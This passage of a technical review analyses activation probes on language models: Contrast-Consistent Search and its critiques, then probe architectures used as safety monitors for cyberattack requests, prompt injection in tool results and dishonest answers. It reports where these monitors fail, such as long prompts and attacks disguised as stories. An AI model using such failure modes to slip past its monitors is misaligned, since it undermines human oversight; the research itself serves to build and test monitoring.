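"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The reported averages leave out one model, T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration. Logistic regression trained with labels on the same contrast pairs reached 83.7%.

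### Simpler objectives on the same pairs

Burns and colleagues also tried two other objectives, both of which use the differences x⁺ − x⁻. One takes their first principal component. The other searches for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, one on each side of zero. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Objective | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
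|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS loss | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| First principal component | 64.6 | 76.5 | 59.9 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 69.2 |
| Two-cluster search | 62.6 | 76.8 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 79.3 | 69.8 |

The simpler methods reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. In 2023, critics concluded from this that almost all of the performance came from the contrast pairs and that the new loss added little.

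The gap may be even smaller. An appendix table in the same paper lists 70.1% and 70.2% for the two simpler methods in what appears to be the same setting, which would reduce each gap to about one point. Even with the original figures, the CCS loss averages 2.0 points above the principal component across the five models, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 5.5 if the models are treated as blocks.

All three methods use contrast pairs, so the table can show that the choice of loss matters little when pairs are used, but not how much the pairs contribute. Measuring that would require running the same objectives without pairs.

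The critics also suggested that the remaining gap might come from the constant b, which CCS has and the simpler methods lack. But b can't improve accuracy by moving the cut-off, because it cancels when CCS compares the two statements in a pair. CCS answers "Yes" when p(x⁺) is greater than p(x⁻). Because the logistic function always increases, this happens when θ·x⁺ + b is greater than θ·x⁻ + b. CCS and the principal component therefore both use the sign of θ·(x⁺ − x⁻). The constant can still affect which θ the training finds, and fitting CCS with and without it would show whether that matters.

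### Principal components already reward consistency

The principal-component baseline is also less different from CCS than it seems. For any direction θ, let s⁺ = θ·x⁺ and s⁻ = θ·x⁻ be the scores of the two texts. Both have a mean of zero because of the normalisation in step 3, so the variance of their difference is

Var(s⁺ − s⁻) = E[(s⁺)²] + E[(s⁻)²] − 2E[s⁺s⁻]

The first principal component is the unit-length direction that maximises this quantity. The two squares are large when scores are far from zero, much as the confidence term favours extreme probabilities. The last term is large when the two texts get scores of opposite sign, which the consistency term also rewards. Principal components and the CCS loss therefore both reward confidence and consistency, but with different formulas. The similar accuracies suggest that the exact formula matters little on these datasets, but they don't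 show that an objective would still work without one of these rewards.

A probe with random weights learns from neither the training pairs nor the loss. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* measured the accuracy of such probes on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using only datasets where a supervised probe reached at least 90%. On some of these datasets, random probes averaged 75%. They can exceed 50% because the evaluation reverses all of a probe's answers if that raises its accuracy, and because many directions in these models are at least weakly related to the right answer.

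The CCS team replied that going from 75% to 95% accuracy still removes four-fifths of the errors. They also doubted that random probes would do as well on most other models and datasets, since UnifiedQA is trained to answer questions and should have an unusually prominent truth direction. On the easy datasets, then, searching for confident and consistent directions raises accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points over using the pairs without a search.

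The same experiments show that the loss doesn't single out one direction. After fitting a CCS probe, the researcher fitted a second constrained to be orthogonal to the first, then a third orthogonal to both, and so on. When CCS was trained on all the datasets together, accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. By contrast, removing the single direction given by the difference in means between true and false texts reduced the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes to about 50%.

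A low loss on the training pairs did not reliably indicate a truth-like probe. On new pairs, the loss was sometimes above 0.20, the loss from giving every text a probability of 0.4. The probes often rated both answers as true or both as false with high confidence. Their accuracy stayed high because CCS counts a pair as correct whenever the correct answer gets the higher probability.

### Removing one term at a time

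To test the two terms of the loss, Schouten and Bloem trained probes on activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7B with both terms, only the confidence term, or only the consistency term, using 30 random starts for each. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation, in per cent, for five datasets on which CCS works well.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
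| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 ± 1 | 66 ± 11 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 96 ± 8 | 64 ± 13 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 98 ± 4 | 70 ± 14 |
| Amazon product reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 ± 0 | 67 ± 9 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 ± 0 | 81 ± 9 | 60 ± 6 |

Removing the consistency term lowers the score by 1.8 points on average, while removing the confidence term lowers it by 30.2. The consistency term still makes the result more dependable, since results on three of the five datasets vary much more between starts without it.

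Burns and colleagues say they included the confidence term to stop the probe from giving everything a probability of 0.5. If that were its only role, other ways of preventing this outcome should work as well. Schouten and Bloem tried fixing the length of θ at one, so that it could not shrink to zero, and removing directions along which the training activations do not vary. With the consistency term alone, accuracy remained between 58% and 77% whichever change they made.

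Consistency is easy to achieve along a direction where activations barely vary. Both scores are then close to zero, so both probabilities are close to 0.5 and add up to almost exactly one regardless of the texts. The confidence term steers the probe towards directions with high variance instead. On the film reviews, probes trained with only the confidence term had an average cosine similarity of more than 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations, compared with close to zero for two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions.

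Schouten and Bloem got these results with a slightly different loss, whose symmetric confidence term also rewards probabilities near one, and their probes had no constant. With the original loss, a probe could minimise the confidence term alone by making its constant b very negative and calling every text false. The consistency term therefore matters more in the original loss than the 1.8 points suggest.

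### Where principal components fail

High variance is a useful guide to truth only if truth is one of the things that vary most. Schouten and Bloem compared CCS with principal components at two tokens, the answer and the full stop after it. They also tested their own objective, which drops the two squared terms from the variance formula and maximises only −2E[s⁺s⁻]. The CCS figures are medians over 30 starts.

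| Dataset | CCS, answer | Principal component, answer | CCS, full stop | Principal component, full stop | Without the squares, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 98 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 | 99 | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon product reviews | 94 | 94 | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 89 |

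The objectives score almost the same at the answer token. At the full stop, with the same pairs, model and layer, the principal component falls to near chance on three of the five datasets. On the cities dataset it scores 51%, compared with 98% for CCS.

The last column helps explain why. Suppose that along the truth direction, one text in each pair scores 1 and the other −1. The squares contribute 1 each to the variance of the difference and the product term contributes 2, for a total of 4. Now suppose some other property varies independently in the two texts, with a variance of 2.5 in each. Its squares contribute 2.5 each and its product term contributes 0, for a total of 5. The first principal component follows the other property because its total is higher. Without the squares, truth would have the higher total, 2 against 0. The CCS loss also penalises the other property, because the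 two probabilities would often not add up to one.

The truth direction was already present in the data. The second principal component classifies 97% of the statements correctly on the cities dataset and 92% on the Amazon reviews. On the comparisons, the fourth component reaches 94%. But someone without labels could not know which component to choose.

So the critics' conclusion holds for the setting Burns and colleagues used, where the answer is the last token, but not in general. The effect of the objective ranges from almost nothing to 47 points, depending on where the activations come from.

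The extraction site also affects CCS. When *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* added short phrases such as "That's right!" after the answer, CCS became much less accurate at GPT-J's last layer, while logistic regression on the same activations was unaffected. CCS did better eight layers earlier, possibly because the last layer mostly holds what the model needs to predict the next token, which makes truth less prominent there but doesn't remove it.

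Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, also kept the pairs and changed the loss. Their midpoint-displacement loss uses the midpoint between a pair's two activations and the displacement from one to the other, and a hyper-parameter sets the balance. One value gives a probe with almost the same weights as CCS, and another gives higher test accuracy, although they call that improvement tentative in the workshop abstract. They used labels to tune the hyper-parameter, so part of the gain may come from supervision that CCS does not have.

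### Pairs with and without labels

To measure how much the pairs contribute, researchers have to compare the same objective with and without them. Making this comparison for both supervised and unsupervised methods also helps, because labels may provide some of the same information as pairs.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley et al., 2023) compares probing methods on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. A good truth probe should keep finding the right answer when the model gives the wrong one. The best method was logistic regression on labeled contrast pairs, which recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. Because the paper ranks whole methods, this result doesn't show how much of the success is due to the pairs.

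*How well do truth probes generalise?* comes closer to answering this question. It combined eight fitting algorithms with 18 training datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13B-chat, then tested each of the roughly 1,500 probes on all 18 datasets. Two of the algorithms, principal components and logistic regression, had both a plain and a grouped version. The grouped version subtracts the mean activation of all the answers to a question from the activation of each answer. When there are two answers, each is left with half the difference between their activations, with opposite signs, so grouping uses the same information as contrast pairs.

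Grouping improved principal components considerably but made less difference to logistic regression. This makes sense because activations for different questions differ in many ways unrelated to truth, such as topic and length. Principal component analysis finds directions of high variance without using labels, so it can easily pick up one of these differences. Logistic regression can use the labels to learn to ignore them. If each question has one true and one false answer, difference in means gives the same direction with or without grouping, because each question's mean cancels.

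The crossed design also shows that the choice of algorithm affects generalisation less than one might expect. Supervised methods did better overall, but seven of the eight algorithms had similar averages. The exception, discriminant analysis, did much worse. The training data could matter a great deal. Among the five datasets based on simple factual statements, one whose examples join two statements about cities with "and" produced probes that generalised far better than the rest, and nobody has convincingly explained why.

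The metric makes these differences hard to interpret. The study divides a probe's accuracy on a dataset by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset. If the best probe for a two-answer dataset is only 62% accurate, random guessing recovers 81% of that accuracy. The small differences between algorithms could partly reflect datasets on which no probe does well.

### The balance of yes and no answers

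Contrast pairs need no labels, but the normalisation in step 3 works as intended only if about half of the questions have the answer "Yes". Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets this way, which required labels.

A simple model shows what happens otherwise. Suppose truth shifts the activation by 1 along some direction if the text is true and by −1 if it is false, and let π be the share of questions whose answer is "Yes". The mean shift is 2π − 1 for the "Yes" texts and 1 − 2π for the "No" texts. After subtracting these means, the difference between the two texts along the truth direction is

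- 4(1 − π) if "Yes" is correct
- −4π if "No" is correct

The variance of the difference is 16π(1 − π).

| Share of "Yes" answers | Difference if "Yes" is correct | Difference if "No" is correct | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.00 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |

Imbalance therefore lowers the variance along the truth direction, so an unsupervised method is more likely to choose a different direction. Even if the method chooses the right direction, zero is the wrong cut-off. If the differences also contain random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the error rate along the truth direction rises from 2% in the balanced case to 31% when 90% of the answers are "Yes", but the AUROC doesn't change. On film reviews, however, the AUROC and accuracy of CCS both fall as the labels become less balanced, so misplaced cut-offs can't be the only problem.

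In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's activations for solutions to school mathematics problems and varied the share of correct solutions. When every training solution was correct, CCS and principal components did much worse than with balanced data, as the model above predicts. When every training solution was incorrect, both methods did at least as well as with balanced data.

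The model predicts that both cases should fail, because the truth signal cancels completely. In practice, the signal is probably stronger for some statements than for others, and subtracting the mean would not remove this variation. That could explain why probes can learn something from one-sided data, but not why incorrect solutions are so much more useful than correct ones.

Imbalance is likely in the applications where unsupervised probes would be most valuable, such as detecting rare malicious actions. Canavan and colleagues also tested probes on sequences of computer commands, a few of which were malicious. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A probe trained with labels on simple number comparisons did not depend on this balance. It reached 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 on Llama 3.1 8B.

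### When something else is more prominent than truth

Contrast pairs isolate truth only if nothing else differs systematically between the two texts. Schouten and Bloem found that this condition fails on COPA, a dataset that asks which of two events is the more plausible cause or effect of a third. CCS had a median accuracy of 55% at the answer token and never exceeded 68%. The top direction found by their own objective separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. For example, after "The host served dinner to his guests", it separated "His guests went hungry" from "His guests were gracious". The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time.

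Neither term of the CCS loss can prevent a probe from learning pleasantness instead of truth. If one of the two events is more pleasant than the other, a probe for pleasantness can be just as consistent and confident as a probe for truth.

Canavan and colleagues tested this weakness more systematically. They took the mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and changed one of the two solutions at random, so that the change carried no information about correctness. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with the chosen solution. Most lost less than five points when the solution had extra punctuation, and less than two when the tense of its verbs was changed. The researchers suggest that the loss depends on how prominent the added feature is to the model.

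Another dataset contained political statements labelled for both factual accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt was about political leaning, every method's answers matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. Almost every method still followed political leaning when the prompt was about factual accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components. In a similar test on news comments, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt was about sexual explicitness.

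CCS and principal components both had this problem, so choosing between their objectives would not have solved it. The problem also affected the probe trained with labels on number comparisons and methods that only prompt the model, so it was not specific to contrast pairs. Canavan and colleagues added the supervised loss on those easy comparisons to the CCS loss, hoping the labels would rule out irrelevant features. This sometimes helped, but not reliably.

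The unsupervised methods also all failed on questions without a correct answer. On a mix of mathematics solutions and political value judgements, some methods ranked the solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, but every unsupervised method's scores varied almost as much on the value judgements as on the mathematics. The confidence term isn't needed to produce this overconfidence, because principal components and prompting showed it without using the term, which pushes probabilities towards the extremes whether or not a question has an answer.

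## Different architectures trained on one objective

To compare probe architectures, researchers keep the training objective fixed, usually cross-entropy on labels, and change the function that turns activations into a score. Comparisons of truth directions mostly do the reverse, keeping the probe linear and changing how it is fitted. Many of the newer architectures are applied to whole prompts or long stretches of reasoning, so they also have to combine thousands of activations into one score.

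### Transformation, score and aggregation

Kramár and colleagues break such probes into three steps. First, a transformation, which is either the identity or a small multilayer network, maps each token's activation xⱼ to a vector yⱼ. The probe then computes one or more scores for each token, which are linear in yⱼ. Finally, an aggregation rule combines the scores of all n tokens.

| Probe | Score of the whole prompt |
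|---|---|
| Mean-pooled linear | (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ |
| Mean-pooled multilayer | (1/n) Σⱼ MLP(xⱼ) |
| Attention | Σₕ [Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)] |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ) |
| Rolling attention | Highest attention-weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens |

Here w, qₕ and vₕ are learned vectors, MLP is the multilayer network, and h indexes the probe's heads, which are parallel copies, each with its own q and v. In an attention probe, q determines each token's weight and v determines its value. When the input is a single token, its weight is always 1, so an attention probe without a multilayer network is equivalent to a linear probe.

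The aggregation rule matters most when prompts vary in length. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token in the prompt scores −0.5. In a 100-token prompt the mean is 0.6, so a mean probe with its cut-off at zero flags the prompt. In a 100,000-token prompt the mean is about −0.5, so the probe misses the request. An attention probe that gives each harmful token 55 times the weight of an ordinary one scores the short prompt 4.6 but the long one −0.4, because the 99,980 ordinary tokens together outweigh the 20 harmful ones. A probe that takes the maximum token score gives both prompts a 5.

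Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness. If tokens are independent and one ordinary token in 100,000 scores above the cut-off, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of setting off the probe, while a prompt of 900,000 tokens is almost certain to. Rolling attention is a compromise. It averages over a window of ten tokens, so a single stray token has less influence, and the window doesn't grow with the prompt.

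The order of pooling and scoring can also matter. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) pools the activations first and then scores the result. The order makes no difference for a linear probe with mean pooling, but it does with max pooling. If two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) and the weights are (1, 1), scoring first gives each token a score of 3, so the maximum is 3. Pooling first gives the entry-by-entry maximum (3, 3), which scores 6. The term "max-pooled linear probe" can therefore refer to different functions in different papers.

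### Long inputs in the Gemini study

Kramár and colleagues trained all the probes in their study of cyberattack requests to Gemini with the same cross-entropy loss. Their standard training set had 3,175 prompts, none of them long, while the long harmless prompts in the test set averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They trained each architecture from 100 random starts and kept the run with the lowest validation loss. The table gives results as percentages. The overall error also covers other kinds of prompt, and it weights false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

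| Transformation | Aggregation in training | Aggregation in use | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Mean | Mean | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| None | Mean | Maximum of running average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Multilayer | Attention | Attention | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Multilayer | Attention | MultiMax | 0.0 | 44.0 | 21.9 |
| Multilayer | MultiMax | MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
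| Multilayer | Rolling attention | Rolling attention | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Multilayer | Rolling attention | MultiMax | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

The first two rows are the most informative because both probes are linear and were trained the same way. Changing only the aggregation rule at test time cut the share of missed long attacks from 99.1% to 1.7%. The linear probe must therefore have scored the harmful passages highly, and averaging hid those scores. A lack of nonlinearity can't explain why the mean-pooled probe failed on long inputs. The new rule still performed poorly overall, because it also flagged 75% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

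Attention showed the same pattern. When MultiMax replaced it after training, the probe caught every long attack but flagged 44% of long harmless prompts. Training with MultiMax from the start reduced that to 7.8%, so a probe can learn to avoid some of the stray high scores if the maximum is used during training. The rules used in training and at inference don't have to match, though, since the probe with the lowest error in the table was trained with rolling attention and used with MultiMax.

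MultiMax was also sensitive to the number of heads, and doubling it from 10 to 20 raised the false-alarm rate on long prompts from 7.8% to 82.1%. For their further experiments, Kramár and colleagues preferred rolling attention in both training and use, because its results varied less between random starts. When they resampled the random starts in a bootstrap comparison, it beat the mean-pooled linear probe every time and the plain attention probe more than 99% of the time. The differences among the best probes were indistinguishable from noise.

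Adding long prompts to the training data also fixed the problem. The ordinary attention probe then missed only 1.3% of long attacks, and its overall error fell from 3.5% to 2.4%, slightly below that of any probe trained on short prompts. Training took 22 times the resources. For attention, better data therefore helped about as much as a better aggregation rule. Nobody has reported results for rolling attention trained on long prompts, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

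Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Even then, their preferred probe missed 26% of multi-turn attacks and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as part of a story.

The special aggregation rules lose their advantage when length does not change between training and use. On 12 public classification datasets with Gemma-2 9B, plain attention probes had a median AUROC of 0.975, tied for the best of all the architectures, and attention probes with MultiMax had 0.969.

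### The linear probe that fell short

In those public tests, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for the logistic regression that Kantamneni and colleagues had published for the same model and datasets. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to their training set-up, because they had chosen its learning rates, batch sizes and penalties for probes with at least 10 or 100 times as many parameters. They therefore used the published logistic regression as their linear reference.

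The attention probe leads the in-house linear probe by 0.161 but the published one by only 0.031. If the in-house probe had been the only baseline, about four-fifths of the apparent gain from the architecture would have come from the weakness of that baseline.

Tuning is a plausible cause. The optimiser, AdamW, usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so with a rate of 0.0001, a weight can move by only about 0.1 in 1,000 steps. In a multilayer network, small changes in successive layers multiply, but a linear probe has only one layer.

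But the shortfall varied widely between datasets, which suggests that something else may have contributed. On news topics the in-house probe matched or nearly matched the published one (0.97 against 0.96 for technology news), but on a dataset about virtue ethics it scored 0.67 against 0.99. The published probe reads the last token, whereas a mean-pooled probe averages over all tokens. Many of the words in a news story indicate its topic, but an ethical judgement may depend on how the end of a text relates to its beginning, and only the last token's representation can draw on the whole text. Retuning the mean-pooled probe would show how much of the gap is due to tuning, but the team reported no such run.

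This weakness probably also affects the Gemini results, since the linear probe there was trained with the same set-up. Better tuning might lower that probe's 6.2% error, but it is unlikely to fix mean pooling on long prompts, because the same scores worked there with a different aggregation rule.

### Token access, nonlinearity or tuning

Two other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether linear probes are good enough. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a reasoning model settles on an answer. They trained probes to predict which of four options DeepSeek-R1 would finally choose, using activations from only part of its written reasoning. Averaged over positions in the reasoning, accuracy on exam questions not used in training was 87.98% for an attention probe and 31.85% for a linear probe with identical hyperparameters. Chance is about 28%.

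In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, by contrast, linear probes were better than multilayer probes at detecting hidden instructions in an agent's tool results.

The studies changed different parts of the architecture. The table shows which combinations each one tried, along with the combinations from the Gemini study.

| Study | One token, linear | One token, multilayer | Mean of all tokens, linear | Learned attention, linear | Learned attention, multilayer |
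|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boppana and colleagues | Yes | – | – | Yes | – |
| *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Kramár and colleagues | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |

The attention probe in *Reasoning Theater*, a design from Kantamneni and colleagues, had access to all the earlier tokens but no multilayer network, so a multilayer network can't explain the 56-point gap. Boppana and colleagues suggest that no single activation consistently encodes the answer throughout a long piece of reasoning, because the model's belief changes at particular tokens. An attention probe can give those tokens more weight and keep using them later.

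The prompt-injection probes' task was easier in this respect because they always read a fixed position, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. By then the model's attention layers may already have moved information from the tool result to that position, so the probe doesn't have to search for it. Position still matters a lot, as probes trained at one position near this marker did not transfer perfectly to neighbouring positions. Finding a single direction that works throughout thousands of tokens of reasoning is a much stricter requirement.

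Tuning is harder to rule out. *Reasoning Theater* chose its shared settings by searching nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty, using only attention probes. In that search, the attention probe reached 88% at a learning rate of 0.001 but only 25.5%, no better than guessing, at 0.00001. Poorly chosen settings could in principle also explain the linear probe's 31.85%. That probe had learned something, since it did slightly better than chance near the end of the reasoning, where the answer should be clearest. Token access is the more likely explanation for most of the gap, but there is no good estimate of how much it explains without a search for the linear probe.

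In the prompt-injection study, the tuning instead favoured the linear probe. The researchers tried 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for it. Its average AUROC on held-out data ranged from 0.919 to 0.970, and the setting they used to compare architectures was close to the best. But the linear probe scored 0.964 in that comparison, so even a perfectly tuned network could have beaten it by at most 0.036.

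The two results are therefore compatible. A linear probe can be enough if the model has gathered the relevant information at a known token, and it can fail if the information is scattered across tokens. For chain-of-thought reasoning, the most useful missing test to confirm this is a linear probe on the mean activation of all the tokens so far, which uses the same tokens as an attention probe but doesn't learn how to weight them. For prompt injection, it is a linear score with learned attention over the tool result. The main Gemini results also lack a linear probe with learned attention, because every probe there that learns token weights also has a multilayer network.

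### What a random-label check can rule out

Boppana and colleagues also trained an identical attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.24%, which they took as evidence that the real probe reads information from the model rather than computing the answers itself.

Giving every question a random label is a weaker check than it looks, because nothing about the training questions then helps with new ones. Even a probe powerful enough to solve the exam would score at chance. Hewitt and Liang's control task avoids this problem because its random tags carry over to the test set. Random labels on new questions are mainly useful for catching leaks between the training and test data.

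The results by layer are better evidence. On DeepSeek-R1, the probes worked from about layer 20 to layer 60 but did much worse on earlier layers, which carry the same text. A probe that solved the questions from the text alone should have had some success on those layers too. On the other main model, GPT-OSS 120B, probes on the first few layers did have some success, so the argument is less convincing for that model.

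### Few positive examples

Tyagi and Heimersheim compared more of the combinations together: linear probes on the last token, linear probes on the mean of all tokens, attention probes without a multilayer network, a probe that compares an activation with the average of each class, and probes on sparse-autoencoder features. They asked what to do with a handful of positive examples and thousands of negative ones, as a developer might have after catching a model misbehaving only a few times. The tasks were detecting spam emails with Gemma-2-9b and detecting dishonest answers from Llama-3.3-70B.

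With one to ten positive examples, keeping all the negatives instead of discarding most of them to balance the classes raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain disappeared on spam and shrank to 0.007 on honesty. The gain also mostly failed to carry over to spam in text messages.

Attention probes were an exception. Their AUROC was lower when negatives dominated the training data, but after balanced training they often caught many positives at a low false-alarm rate. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that a large number of negatives overwhelms the probes.

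The loss may be responsible rather than the architecture. The linear and sparse-autoencoder probes used a loss weighted to give both classes the same total influence, but the paper describes no such weighting for the attention probes. With 3 positives and 1,750 negatives, plain cross-entropy gives the negatives 583 times the total influence of the positives. A probe that assigns every email a 0.17% probability of being positive has an average loss of 0.013. Even perfect separation of the classes can't reduce that loss by more than 0.013, and the early-stopping rule for attention probes ignores improvements smaller than 0.005. If the rule monitored the plain loss, training could have stopped before the probe learned much about the positives.

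The probes also used different optimisers and penalties, so this is a comparison of whole methods. That suits its practical purpose, because someone with three positive examples can't spare any for validation and benefits from an architecture that works with default settings. To isolate the architecture, the attention probe would need the same class weights as the linear one. Class balancing had already helped an attention probe substantially in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*.

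The effect of adding synthetic positives also depended on the architecture. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features kept improving when a language model expanded the set of positives to 10 or 20 times its original size. Linear probes gained less at those sizes, and probes that use class averages got much worse, possibly because repetitive synthetic emails shifted the average of the positive class.

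### A gap that mostly comes from the labels

The two deployed probes in *Anatomy of Post-Training* differ in both loss and architecture, but the paper's appendix has the scores needed to separate the two effects. The probes detect five features of style in a model's responses, such as bold type, emoji and tables. Simple text rules can mark exactly which tokens contain each feature, so the researchers could label either individual tokens or whole responses. The scores below are averages over the five styles. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that have the feature) and recall (the share of tokens with the feature that the probe flags).

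| Probe | Objective | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (deployed) | Pairwise, with another style among the negatives | 0.781 | 0.980 |
| Linear | Pairwise | 0.788 | 0.981 |
| Linear | Cross-entropy, labels for whole responses | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| Linear | Cross-entropy, labels for tokens | 0.928 | 0.996 |
| Attention (deployed) | Cross-entropy, labels for tokens | 0.960 | 0.998 |

The deployed attention probe has an F1 0.179 higher than the deployed linear probe. A linear probe trained with the attention probe's objective and labels reaches an F1 of 0.928, so the architecture accounts for only 0.032 of the gap. The 95% interval for that 0.032 difference is about −0.05 to 0.11 when the five styles are treated as blocks. The attention probe was clearly better on tables and bold type and slightly worse on horizontal rules, and both probes were perfect on dashes.

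The type of loss doesn't explain most of the remaining gap either. With cross-entropy and a linear probe, labeling tokens instead of whole responses raised F1 by 0.129. The pairwise probes score almost the same as the cross-entropy probe trained on whole-response labels, which suggests that they were trained on whole-response labels too. If so, the pairwise loss itself lowered F1 by only about 0.01, and more precise labels account for most of the gap between the deployed probes.

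Even the 0.032 may overstate attention's advantage. For the attention probe, the researchers searched over the number of heads, the learning rate, the weight penalty and whether to add a linear score for each token to the attention output, then chose the setting with the best F1 on held-out data. They list only one setting for the linear probe. The attention probe they deployed included the linear scores, so it contained a linear probe.

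The published scores include no attention probe with a pairwise loss. The researchers say they did not train one on pairs of tokens because an attention probe's score for a token also depends on the tokens before it, and they couldn't ensure that each pair of positions in a positive and a neutral response belonged to opposite classes. A pairwise loss on whole responses avoids this problem. The researchers report training attention probes with that loss, but their table of scores omits them, so the interaction between loss and architecture remains unknown.

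### A task that favours nonlinear probes

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) make the clearest recent case for nonlinearity. Every probe in their comparison reads one token, so token access can't explain the differences. They asked three small models trivia questions, appended the word "True" or "False" to each answer, and trained probes to tell whether the appended word was right. They trained on TriviaQA and tested on two other question sets. The table gives AUROCs, with "n.s." marking scores not significantly above chance.

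| Model and test set | Multilayer | Logistic regression | Discriminant analysis | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.703 | 0.616 |
| Gemma-2 2B, PopQA | 0.653 | n.s. | 0.558 | n.s. |
| Llama-3.2 3B, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.597 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.661 | 0.589 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.612 | 0.643 | 0.671 |
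| Qwen-2.5 3B, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.672 |

The multilayer probe came first in five of the six tests, beating the best linear probe by 0.007 to 0.095. In the sixth, PopQA, it was 0.099 behind. That result may be partly an artefact, because models often asked for clarification instead of answering, and the automatic grading counted these replies as wrong.

Logistic regression is the natural linear probe to compare with the multilayer probe because it is the only one here trained with the same loss. However, Bhandari and colleagues searched 16 combinations of learning rate and batch size for the multilayer probe but kept the penalty for logistic regression fixed. On the validation data, discriminant analysis beat logistic regression by 0.03 to 0.04 on every model. Two linear methods should usually score closer than that with hundreds of examples per activation dimension, so better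 tuning might have improved the logistic regression.

The first version of discriminant analysis for Llama used 20,000 examples. Refitting it on all 1.22 million raised its AUROC on TriviaQA by 0.054 and closed 41% of its gap to the multilayer probe. Adjusting the covariance estimate after that changed the score by no more than 0.01, so poor covariance estimates don't explain the rest of the gap. The multilayer probe still led discriminant analysis by 0.05 to 0.10 on TriviaQA across the three models.

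A small network can outperform a linear probe because of how the labels are defined. Suppose each input is an answer followed by the word "True" or "False", and the probe must predict whether that word is right. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let t be 1 for "True" and −1 for "False", so the word is right when c = t. If the model stores c and t along separate directions, a linear probe on those directions computes αc + βt + γ for some numbers α, β and γ. This score averages γ over the two combinations where the word is right and also over the two where it is wrong, so the probe can't separate the two cases. A small network can compute |c + t| − 1, which is 1 when the word is right and −1 when it is wrong. It would get every case right even if the model had never compared the word with the answer.

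This also weakens the protection against shortcuts. Bhandari and colleagues balanced their data so that no property of the answer alone, such as its length, predicts the label. But if correct answers tend to be shorter, a nonlinear probe, unlike a linear one, can combine length with the appended word to do better than chance. The researchers acknowledge that their multilayer probes may be doing something like this and may still be open to such confounders.

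Fitting one logistic regression to the prompts that end in "True" and another to those that end in "False" would help to explain why the network outperforms the linear probe. The appended word is known in advance, so using separate linear probes accounts for it without any hidden layers. If the pair matched the network, correctness itself could well be linear in the activations, and the network's lead would come from combining correctness with the appended word. Training the same network on only the answer's length and the appended word would show how much of its score could come from those two features.

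## Sparse autoencoders and language models that describe activations

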